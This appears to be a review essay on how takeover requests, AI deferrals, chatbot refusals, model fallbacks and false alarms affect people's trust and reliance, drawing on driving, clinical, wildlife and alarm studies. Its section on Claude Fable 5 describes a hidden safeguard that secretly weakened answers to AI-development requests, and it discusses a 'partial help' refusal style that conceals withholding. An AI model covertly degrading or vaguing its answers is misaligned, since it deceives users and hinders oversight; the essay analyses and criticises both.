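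All 31 participants received one takeover request early in the drive and another near the end. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned between the two requests. It signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and the participant then drove manually for a short time. The researchers called this a malfunction, but it was also a fallback, because the car detected the problem and stopped safely. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of fallback.

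| Point in the drive | Trust, no malfunction | Trust, malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first takeover request | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| Just after it | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| After more automated driving | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| After the malfunction, or at the same point without one | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| One overtaking manoeuvre later | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| Before the second takeover request | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Just after it | 5.12 | 5.80 |
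| After a final automated stretch | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Across both groups, the first request lowered trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but it returned to 5.52 by the next rating in automated mode. In the group that experienced the malfunction, trust then fell by 0.63 points. It also fell by 0.11 in the other group, possibly because a longer questionnaire at that point made people more critical, so the malfunction probably accounts for about half a point. After one more overtaking manoeuvre, trust was slightly higher than before the malfunction. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust before the second request.

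Trust fell by about 0.4 points after the second request and, instead of recovering, fell by another 0.2 during the last automated stretch. This downward trend was significant in both groups. Repeated requests may do more lasting damage than a single one, but the session ended there, so trust had only one chance to recover. The last rating also used the longer questionnaire. An earlier study that the Ulm researchers cite found no permanent loss of trust from repeated requests.

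All these drops could be smaller than they would be for an unprepared driver, because every participant had experienced one takeover request and one harmless malfunction in a practice drive before the events in the table.

### What changes when drivers know in advance

In the second Ulm experiment, the researchers dropped the takeover requests and varied what 47 new participants knew about malfunctions. They told half of them only that the car would switch to a safe mode if something went wrong. They told the other half that large reflecting surfaces, such as the white side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, explained the safe mode in detail, and let them experience a malfunction.

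When the car later malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the 11 people given little information, then returned to 5.55 by the next rating. Among the 12 given the full explanation, it fell from 5.75 to 5.67, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The published analysis tested each group separately, so it doesn't establish how much smaller the drop was in the fully informed group, and any estimate from groups this small would be rough.

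The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Participants in the first experiment had also practised with a malfunction, but nobody had told them the cause, and they still lost 0.63 points. A driver who knows that white lorries can confuse the sensors has reason to attribute the stop to that, rather than wonder what else the car can't handle.

Telling people about malfunctions did not significantly lower their trust before the main drive. Trust averaged 5.19 with the full explanation and 5.33 without it, but an experiment this small could easily miss a half-point difference. In another simulator experiment, drivers prepared for takeover requests through a description, direct experience, both or neither. The unprepared group, however, reported the highest trust, both before and after using the system. Trust rose in all four groups after use.

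In the same experiment, preparation improved drivers' performance more in their first takeover than in their second, presumably because the unprepared group had by then experienced one. This fits the idea that people handle a first failure badly because they don't expect it. It also suggests that the unprepared drivers' higher trust was not desirable, since they were the least ready to take over. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that takeover times get shorter as drivers gain experience with automation.

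### The same failure with and without a warning

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison between an announced failure and a silent one. The simulated car followed another vehicle at a safe distance for a few minutes and then began to tailgate it. In two of each person's four drives, the message "Warning: Please Brake" appeared once the cars were less than five seconds from colliding at their current speeds. In the other two, the driver had to notice the shrinking gap without a warning. The car did not stop itself in any of the drives, so even the announced failure was less safe than the fallbacks at Ulm.

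After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decision and how trustworthy it was. Among the 50 participants with usable data, the average of the three ratings was 4.66 out of 7 with the warning and 3.90 without it. The warning made more difference in light traffic (4.96 versus 3.89) than in heavy traffic (4.35 versus 3.89).

Some of that gap may not reflect trust in the usual sense, because one of the three questions was about understanding, and a warning makes a failure easier to understand. Warned drivers may also have crashed less often and rated the car higher for that reason. Correa-Jullian and colleagues reported only the questionnaire results in 2026 and planned to analyse crashes and reaction times later.

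The change over the whole session was much larger than the difference between conditions. Beforehand, 74% of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but only 28% did afterwards. The car failed in every drive, four times in about 20 minutes, and no group had a car that worked properly. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how one failure would affect someone who has used a car for months.

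A comparison across experiments loosely supports the warning result. At Ulm, the first takeover request lowered average trust by about 4% and the announced malfunction lowered it by 11%. Among Ebinger and colleagues' drivers, trust fell by 31 to 35% after an unannounced swerve. The lack of warning can't explain the whole difference, because a swerve is also more dangerous than a stop at the side of the road, and those drivers gave their ratings only ten seconds after the swerve ended.

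Far fewer experiments measure where drivers look than measure their opinions. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, drivers looked at the road more at the first swerve, but the increase faded as quickly as it had appeared, and by the end of the drive they were monitoring about as much as at the start. Trust took longer to recover, so for a while drivers had gone back to their videos in a car they still trusted less than before. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), however, found that drivers with higher trust in a simulated car paid less attention to monitoring it.

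Reaction times after warnings and silent failures are harder to compare. Researchers can start timing a warned driver when the tone sounds. After a silent failure, they must decide when the failure became visible, and the measured time includes however long the driver took to notice it. A driver who reacts four seconds after a car starts to drift may have needed three seconds to see the problem and one to act, while a warned driver only has to understand the reason for the warning and act.

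### What drivers do on real roads

Participants in a simulator are in no danger. In the Ulm study, the penalty for crashing was losing the Tetris score. Simulated handovers also come unnaturally close together, because researchers need to fit several into a session of an hour or so. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine handovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. People who get a handover every few minutes probably expect the next one.

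On real roads the intervals are longer. Fourteen drivers from the Boston area each used a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. It handed back control 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. In the ten seconds before a handover, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Most had at least one hand on it within 1.5 seconds of the request. Drivers took over in 2.4 seconds on average when they had no hands on the wheel, and in 1.8 seconds when they had at least one hand on it.

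The Cadillac drivers' eyes took longer to settle. After the request, the share of glances at the road fell from 80% to 69%, while glances at the instrument panel rose from about 6% to 24%. Attention began to return to the road only after about six seconds. The drivers were apparently looking for an explanation or checking what the car was still doing, since it still controlled the speed in 89% of cases. So an announced handover can draw a driver's eyes away from the road, whereas the silent swerve in the simulator drew them towards it. But the Cadillac drivers were watching the road most of the time to begin with, while many in the simulator were watching YouTube.

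Most real takeovers happen without a request from the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206. Among takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off in 65.6%, usually by less than a tenth of a second. This order partly reflects how the cars work, because pressing the brake often switches the system off.

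Taking control did not end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 5 metres a second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in when the automation switched off, and in 78.5% of them the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. By their estimate, half of these conflicts had eased after about two seconds. A fast takeover can therefore still leave a driver very close to the car in front. This is not evidence that the automation would have done better, because drivers tend to step in when a situation is getting worse, and brakes need time to work.

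Some of these cases look like undetected errors. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 97 of them, the video clearly showed a vehicle ahead, but it was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings don't show why, but the drivers had to rely on their own eyes.

None of this shows how people change with repeated experience. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, also a Level 2 system. Here the driver's own inattention triggers the warning sequence. If the car detects no hand movement on the wheel, it flashes a light, then adds one tone, then two. Finally it sounds a continuous tone, slows down and locks the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

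Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that went beyond the flashing light fell 64% per mile, and lockouts fell from nine to one. Drivers had learned to respond before the alerts escalated. But alerts that ended at the flashing light became 26% more common, and in the seconds around them, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to respond.

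The 16 lockouts are too few to show whether losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip made anyone more careful. One driver had 12 of them, and after three of these the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, once within two seconds of the lockout.

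## When an AI abstains, refuses or switches to a weaker model

When a diagnostic tool withholds a score or a chatbot declines a question, the user has to work out what that means, whereas a driver who gets a takeover request only has to take over. The user may think a missing score or answer means that the case is hard, or that the system found nothing worth reporting.

### The assumption that people decide as if there were no AI

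In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest, leaving those to a person. Engineers usually evaluate such systems by simulation, using records of how people and the AI decided the same cases separately. They count the AI's answer where it would have answered and the person's answer where it would have abstained. Suppose a tool would answer 80 of 100 cases and get 76 right, and doctors working alone got 12 of the other 20 right. The simulated team gets 88 right.

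This calculation assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides as she would without AI. If the message makes her more careful and she gets 14 of the 20 right, the team gets 90 right. If it misleads her and she gets only 10 right, the team gets 86 right.

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with their 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated nine patients, drawn from 45 real cases. They treated the first three without AI and the other six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. One group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones, while the other saw the deferral message in place of the marked predictions. For each patient, clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

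The table covers only decisions about conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for withholding. A missed treatment is one a patient needed but didn't get, and a needless treatment is one a patient got but didn't need.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
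| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians wrong predictions led them to give more needless treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in needless treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. When the tool deferred on a condition, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment for it, compared with 31% when they worked without the tool (p < .05). Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatments may do more harm than needless ones in acute respiratory failure.

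The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The difference between 55% and 62% was not significant. The researchers compared each group with the unaided decisions, not with the other group, so they didn't test whether withholding improved accuracy from 50% to 55%. The three rows come from separate statistical models and aren't quite consistent, since an overall error rate of 45% should lie between the rates of missed and needless treatment. Because the unaided cases always came first, tiredness during the 20-minute survey could explain part of the decline.

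### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. They may also have shown availability bias, judging the conditions with visible scores more likely because those came to mind more easily than the conditions whose scores were withheld.

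Both explanations imply that clinicians became less willing to treat the withheld conditions in general, so needless treatments should have fallen as missed treatments rose. Instead, they stayed at about 40%, although that estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 19% to 68%) and a real fall is possible. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that clinicians got worse at telling who needed treatment. Perhaps some read the deferral as a "no" while others grew tired and made more mistakes of both kinds.

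Clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their own practice seemed to do better when the AI deferred. The rate of missed treatments was higher after a deferral than without AI, by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had not used such a tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points in the inexperienced group and 9 points in the experienced group. Withholding those predictions recovered 3 points in the inexperienced group and all 9 in the experienced group.

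This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance because the study was too small for reliable subgroup results. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If experience itself explains it, training could help, but the experiment didn't compare clinicians with and without training.

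### When telling people about a deferral helped

In an earlier experiment, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021) found that a deferral message improved people's decisions. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI sorted the photographs and deferred to people when its confidence score fell within a middle range, about 1% of the time. The researchers chose the range by the usual simulation, then tested what people did with the deferred photographs.

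Each of 198 online participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 photographs that an AI had deferred to humans. Each photograph came with one of four messages, depending on whether the researchers revealed the deferral and whether they revealed the AI's prediction. The table shows how often participants were right. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
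|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised accuracy by 3.5 points (p < .001), or less than one extra correct answer in 20 photographs. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each one. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool deferred than when they worked alone, but their decisions were no better.

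Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate, because wrong predictions influenced them more than correct ones. When the message contained only the prediction, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on photographs the AI got wrong and rose by 5.1 points on those it got right. People already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so its correct predictions could improve fewer answers. The AI also got nine out of ten practice examples right, which may have encouraged people to follow it.

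Part of this harm comes from the choice of photographs. The researchers chose them so that the AI was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If it had been right that often in the study, and each prediction had influenced people just as much, the average loss would have been about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The case for mentioning a deferral is therefore stronger than the case for hiding the prediction.

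The photographs without a message are also an imperfect stand-in for working without AI. Participants knew that an AI was helping to sort the photographs and sometimes deferred, but not that it had deferred on all 80. They may have assumed that a photograph without a message was easy and looked at it less carefully. In the real workflow, human reviewers would see only deferred photographs, so the message might help them less.

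### One missing answer or several

The two experiments may disagree because the wildlife task had one answer and the medical task had three. When the wildlife AI deferred and its prediction stayed hidden, participants learned only that the photograph was hard. When the medical AI deferred on one condition, clinicians could still see its scores for the others. For example, a tool might score a patient 90 for pneumonia and 15 for heart failure, but defer on COPD. Pneumonia is enough to explain the patient's trouble breathing, so the clinician has less reason to look for a second cause, even though patients often have more than one.

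The tasks also differ in how much a second look can help. A wildlife photograph contains all the evidence, so looking harder can reveal a distant gazelle, but a clinician who rereads ambiguous test results may learn nothing new. Researchers could test whether the remaining scores distract clinicians by having a tool withhold one score for some patients and all three for others. If the scores are distracting, clinicians should miss fewer treatments when the tool withholds all three.

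Both experiments measured how well people handled the deferred case itself, but neither isolated how a deferral affected their reliance on the system's next answer. Jabbour and colleagues may have the data to do so, because their clinicians also saw correct scores for other conditions and patients, in random order. The researchers could compare how often clinicians followed those scores before and after first seeing a deferral, but the main analysis leaves those decisions out. Bondi and colleagues mixed all four messages within each person's 80 photographs, so any lasting effect of a deferral would have spread across all four experimental conditions.

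### How people judge a chatbot that refuses

Research on refusals by language models comes closer to measuring what people think of the system's other answers, although it mostly relies on ratings. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. Half of its other answers were correct and half were plausible but false.

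People were least satisfied with refusals. They preferred even false answers, although they rated those less accurate than correct ones. Giving a short reason, such as that the chatbot had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 in the groups that saw two of them. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The reason may have become less convincing with repetition.

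However, refusals did not noticeably change people's opinion of the chatbot. People who had seen refusals and people who hadn't rated its other answers as similarly accurate. Their overall ratings, which combined trust, usefulness, intention to use the system again and other impressions, did not differ significantly either. Based on the published spread of scores, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way on a 5-point scale, so the study could have missed a small effect. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated a chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than one that did.

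Nahar and colleagues replaced equal numbers of a chatbot's correct and false answers with refusals, so refusing did not make its other answers more accurate. Participants gave those answers no extra trust. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment, but this chatbot's caution wasn't discerning. Participants also never learned which answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would come to trust a chatbot that refused mainly when it would have been wrong. The researchers also couldn't test whether a refusal changed how people judged the very next answer.

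### Reasons, alternatives and partial help

The wording of a refusal also affects how people receive it. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models decline requests, Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people often considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that offered information or an alternative.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of chatbot responses: refusing outright, refusing with a reason, offering something related, helping partially and helping fully. Each of the 480 participants rated eight responses on several scales, including how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. The responses were to requests that could be innocent or harmful. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to rework into something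 offensive.

The ratings depended mostly on whether the response matched what participants expected. The motive the researchers assigned them made almost no difference, and participants preferred full help even when that motive was harmful. Partial help was rated next best, and it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with an outright refusal.

Zheng and colleagues defined partial help as a deliberately vague answer that seems cooperative and doesn't disclose that the chatbot is holding back. People who don't notice the refusal can't be annoyed by it, so ratings taken immediately afterwards may make this approach look better than it is. Those ratings also don't measure how people would react if they later discovered that the vagueness was deliberate. In an honest version, the chatbot would give the same general information and say that it was leaving something out. In the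 closest response tested, the chatbot openly declined the request and offered related information, and people liked this less than the vague answer.

These experiments show that giving a reason or some useful information makes a refusal less unpleasant. They didn't test whether it also keeps people using the chatbot, because participants only rated their willingness to use it again and had no chance to return on a later day.

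### Showing uncertainty over several days

An unsure system can also give an answer and show how uncertain it is. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested this with drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. A tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated what they would earn. Of the 51 drivers who started, 33 used the tool for the full seven days. After each day, drivers rated their trust and reported whether they intended to rely on the tool the next day.

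Each driver used one of four versions. The basic version gave a single estimate of the week's earnings and an estimate for each hour. Another replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. A third added optimistic and pessimistic estimates, taken from the 90th and 10th percentiles of past earnings. The last gave the same range in more careful language, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

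Showing ranges increased drivers' trust in the tool, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making potential errors more visible. More detailed estimates and more careful wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. Trust was also higher when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated, at about 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

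Ranges may help because they turn some apparent errors into correct forecasts. If a tool estimates $150 and the driver earns $120, the estimate looks wrong, but a range of $110 to $190 would have included the $120. However, a range wide enough to always be right would be useless for planning a working day.

The evidence is thin, because each version started with only about 13 drivers and a third of the drivers dropped out. Chen and colleagues also counted a missed survey as a sign that a driver had stopped relying on the tool, though the driver may just have been busy. But the drivers had their own income at stake and used the tool for days, and neither was true in the refusal experiments.

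### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with a fallback that sends some requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

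Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users get a notice when a conversation switches to a weaker model, and that a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

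Fable 5 hands over a biology question because a good answer might help someone cause harm. Unlike the deferrals in the medical and wildlife experiments, this fallback is not a sign that the model's own answer would probably be wrong, so a user who concludes that Fable 5 is weak at biology has misunderstood it. She still has reason to check the answer more carefully, because a less capable model wrote it.

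Users may also differ widely from the 5% average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety and capability report on the model, reports a programming test in which 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the same model without these safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Someone who does this kind of work could see the fallback notice often, while someone who uses the model to plan meals may never see it.

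At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective without notifying the user. The company had disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

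AI researchers and developers objected within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests of this kind would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests.

Making the restriction visible resolved only some of the complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion", and a notice addresses at least the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while limiting others, which is still true when the limits are disclosed. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

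Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had initially blocked almost all biology questions because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the company's tests, the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

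An update like this makes a fallback more likely to be warranted. Suppose that 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks were warranted before August (an invented figure) and that the new classifier still catches all 10. After an 85% cut, 15 fallbacks remain, and two thirds of them are warranted. A user who learned in June that the notice was usually a false alarm would now be wrong to dismiss it, but she couldn't tell that from the notice itself.

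### Visible and hidden fallbacks

The main argument for visible fallbacks is that users need to know when to check an answer more carefully. If a system secretly weakens an answer, the user may accept it because the system is usually good, just as she might accept an undetected error. If she notices the problem, she may conclude that the system is bad at that kind of task and stop using it for similar tasks that it would handle well.

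Hidden fallbacks can also make people doubt answers that the system has not weakened. How reasonable that doubt is depends on how often the user's work triggers the safeguard. Suppose that 5% of a model's ordinary answers are poor, and that every secretly weakened answer is poor. If the system weakens 0.03% of answers overall, the chance that a poor answer was deliberately weakened is about 0.6%. But for someone whose work often triggers the safeguard, such as a researcher who builds language models, the system might weaken 30% of answers, and that chance would be about 90%.

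Users who see a fallback on a harmless question can also report it, as Anthropic asks them to. When fallbacks are hidden, the people best placed to spot unnecessary ones don't know they have happened. This makes it hard for anyone outside a company to check its claim that a hidden safeguard rarely affects harmless requests.

The argument for hidden fallbacks is that people who want to misuse the system also see any notice. Anthropic explained, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. In another part of the statement, quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable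 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), it warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

Honest users may face a choice between frequent fallbacks they can see and rarer ones they can't. Visible ones seem better for them in most cases. An unnecessary visible fallback gives them a somewhat worse answer, but it still comes from a capable model and they know its source. An unnecessary hidden one could lead them to act on a bad answer. But visible fallbacks become less useful if they are so common that people stop paying attention to them.

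Hiding a fallback is easier to defend when a single misuse could be catastrophic and telling the user about the fallback would make that misuse much more likely. Anthropic's choices don't fit that defence well. It used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared catastrophic misuse, but a hidden safeguard for AI development, where it said it was uncertain how severe the risks were. Anthropic said it hid the safeguard largely to release the model sooner.

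A company could also publish the general rule without announcing each time it applies. Anthropic's first policy did this, since anyone who read the system card could learn that some answers would be weaker. People then know enough to object to the policy, but not enough to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

### What nobody seems to have measured

No one appears to have published measurements of how Fable 5's fallbacks affect users' reliance. Anthropic has reported how often the fallbacks occur and how much the August update reduced them, but not whether users then check the weaker model's answers more carefully, go back to Fable 5 or use Fable 5 less. The reaction to the hidden safeguard is poor evidence of these effects because the people who complained publicly were mostly AI specialists responding to a policy, not necessarily to an answer they had received.

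The August update offers a way to find out. Anthropic changed the biology classifier first on its own apps and developer platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. During the gap, business customers doing similar biology work would have seen different numbers of fallbacks depending on which platform they used. Anthropic or its customers could compare how often people in each group accepted, edited or double-checked Fable 5's answers to questions that triggered no fallback. The groups might differ in other ways, so the comparison should also include their behavior before the update.

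## How frequent fallbacks can weaken oversight

Few experiments have exposed people to repeated fallbacks, but pilots, nurses and plant operators have worked for decades with alarms that are often wrong. Alarms and fallbacks both signal that a case needs a person's attention. An unnecessary fallback resembles a false alarm, because the person steps in when she isn't needed, and an undetected error resembles a miss, because she gets no warning when she is.

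### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. This is narrower than reliance on a system in general, so "narrow reliance" is a clearer name. A nurse who runs to every alarm but still checks patients whose monitors are quiet has high compliance and low narrow reliance.

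Meyer's earlier work implied that the two kinds of error have separate effects. False alarms should make people slower to act on alarms, and misses should make them keep watch even when the alarm is silent. If fallbacks work the same way, unnecessary ones would make people careless with the cases a system hands back, and errors the system didn't catch would make people who notice them check the cases it answers.

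### Why most fallbacks can be unnecessary

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cases need a person. A system flags 9 of those 10 and also flags 4% of the 990 safe cases, or 39.6 on average. Only 9 of its 48.6 flags are warranted, about 19%. The table shows how changing one of these numbers affects that share.

| Cases that need a person (of 1,000) | Share of those flagged | Share of safe cases flagged | Flags that are warranted |
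|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 100 | 90% | 4% | 71% |
| 5 | 90% | 4% | 10% |

Catching the tenth dangerous case hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, because the false flags come from the much larger pool of safe cases. Flagging 1% of safe cases instead of 4% raises that share to 48%, but in practice a system that flags less often usually misses more dangerous cases. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings.

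In the last row, the AI has improved until only 5 cases in 1,000 need a person, but it flags safe cases as often as before, so nine in ten of its fallbacks are unnecessary. This is awkward for developers because the fallbacks would look worse to users even though the system had improved.

In the original example, about 951 cases pass without a flag, and only one of them has an error that a person needs to catch. Finding it could mean reading every answer, so most people will sensibly stop checking, and the error will get through.

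### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) directly compared the effects of false alarms and misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Over 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range 40 times. One group worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that called out when it detected a problem. The aid made no errors for one group, gave 32 false alarms for another, and missed 32 of the 40 problems for the third.

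Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students without any aid took 0.91 seconds to respond to a problem, so people responded more slowly with false alarms than with no aid. Misses did not slow responses to true alarms, and students whose aid missed problems took 0.37 seconds.

False alarms also seemed to weaken narrow reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a problem, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. But even while it was silent, they steered worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms hurt both tendencies, while misses hurt only one.

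That conclusion may depend on how often the alarm sounded. The aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students knew an alarm was almost certain and would be false nearly half the time. Looking at the gauge early was a reasonable way to prepare. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the slow responses counted against it. Each group also had only about eight people.

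An experiment that more closely resembled fallbacks found a different pattern. In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2014), 40 students searched for letters while an automated system steered a vehicle along a line. A separate alert system was meant to warn them when the steering failed. False alerts made students slower to respond to a later true alert but did not lower their trust in the steering. Missed alerts lowered trust in both the alerts and the steering, even though the steering was no worse.

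This suggests that unnecessary fallbacks could make people slower to take over without lowering their opinion of a system's answers. It is consistent with Sanchez's tractor experiment, where false alarms mainly led people to check while the alarm was on. But the steering result is a trust rating and doesn't measure how closely people watched the steering.

### The cry-wolf effect

People may respond late to true alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all or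 none.

Matching is a poor strategy if a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. With the system whose flags are warranted 19% of the time, someone who acts on a random 19% of them would handle fewer than two of the nine cases that need her and waste time on seven or eight safe ones. Acting on every flag would catch all nine, and ignoring every flag would at least save her the time.

People respond to alarms quite differently when they can check whether the alarms are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and between 10% and 90% of its alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants could not inspect the containers. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were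 true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

In the second experiment, participants could inspect a container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people inspected most of the containers and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. As a result, they did less work on their other task. Lengthening the inspection to 14 seconds changed little.

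Giving people a third task did bring the effect back. In the group with 10% true alarms, participants ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. The extra work also made people trust the system more when it raised no alarm. When 93% of unflagged containers were fine, participants with two tasks inspected about 40% of them, while those with three inspected about 9%. So a busy person may neglect both the cases a system passes to them and the cases it handles itself.

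Each experiment involved at most about an hour of alarm work, so none can show what months of false alarms would do. The experiments suggest that a fallback should come with the information needed to judge the case, and that this information will help less if the person has no time to use it.

### Controllers who still responded to true alerts

Some of the best evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly.

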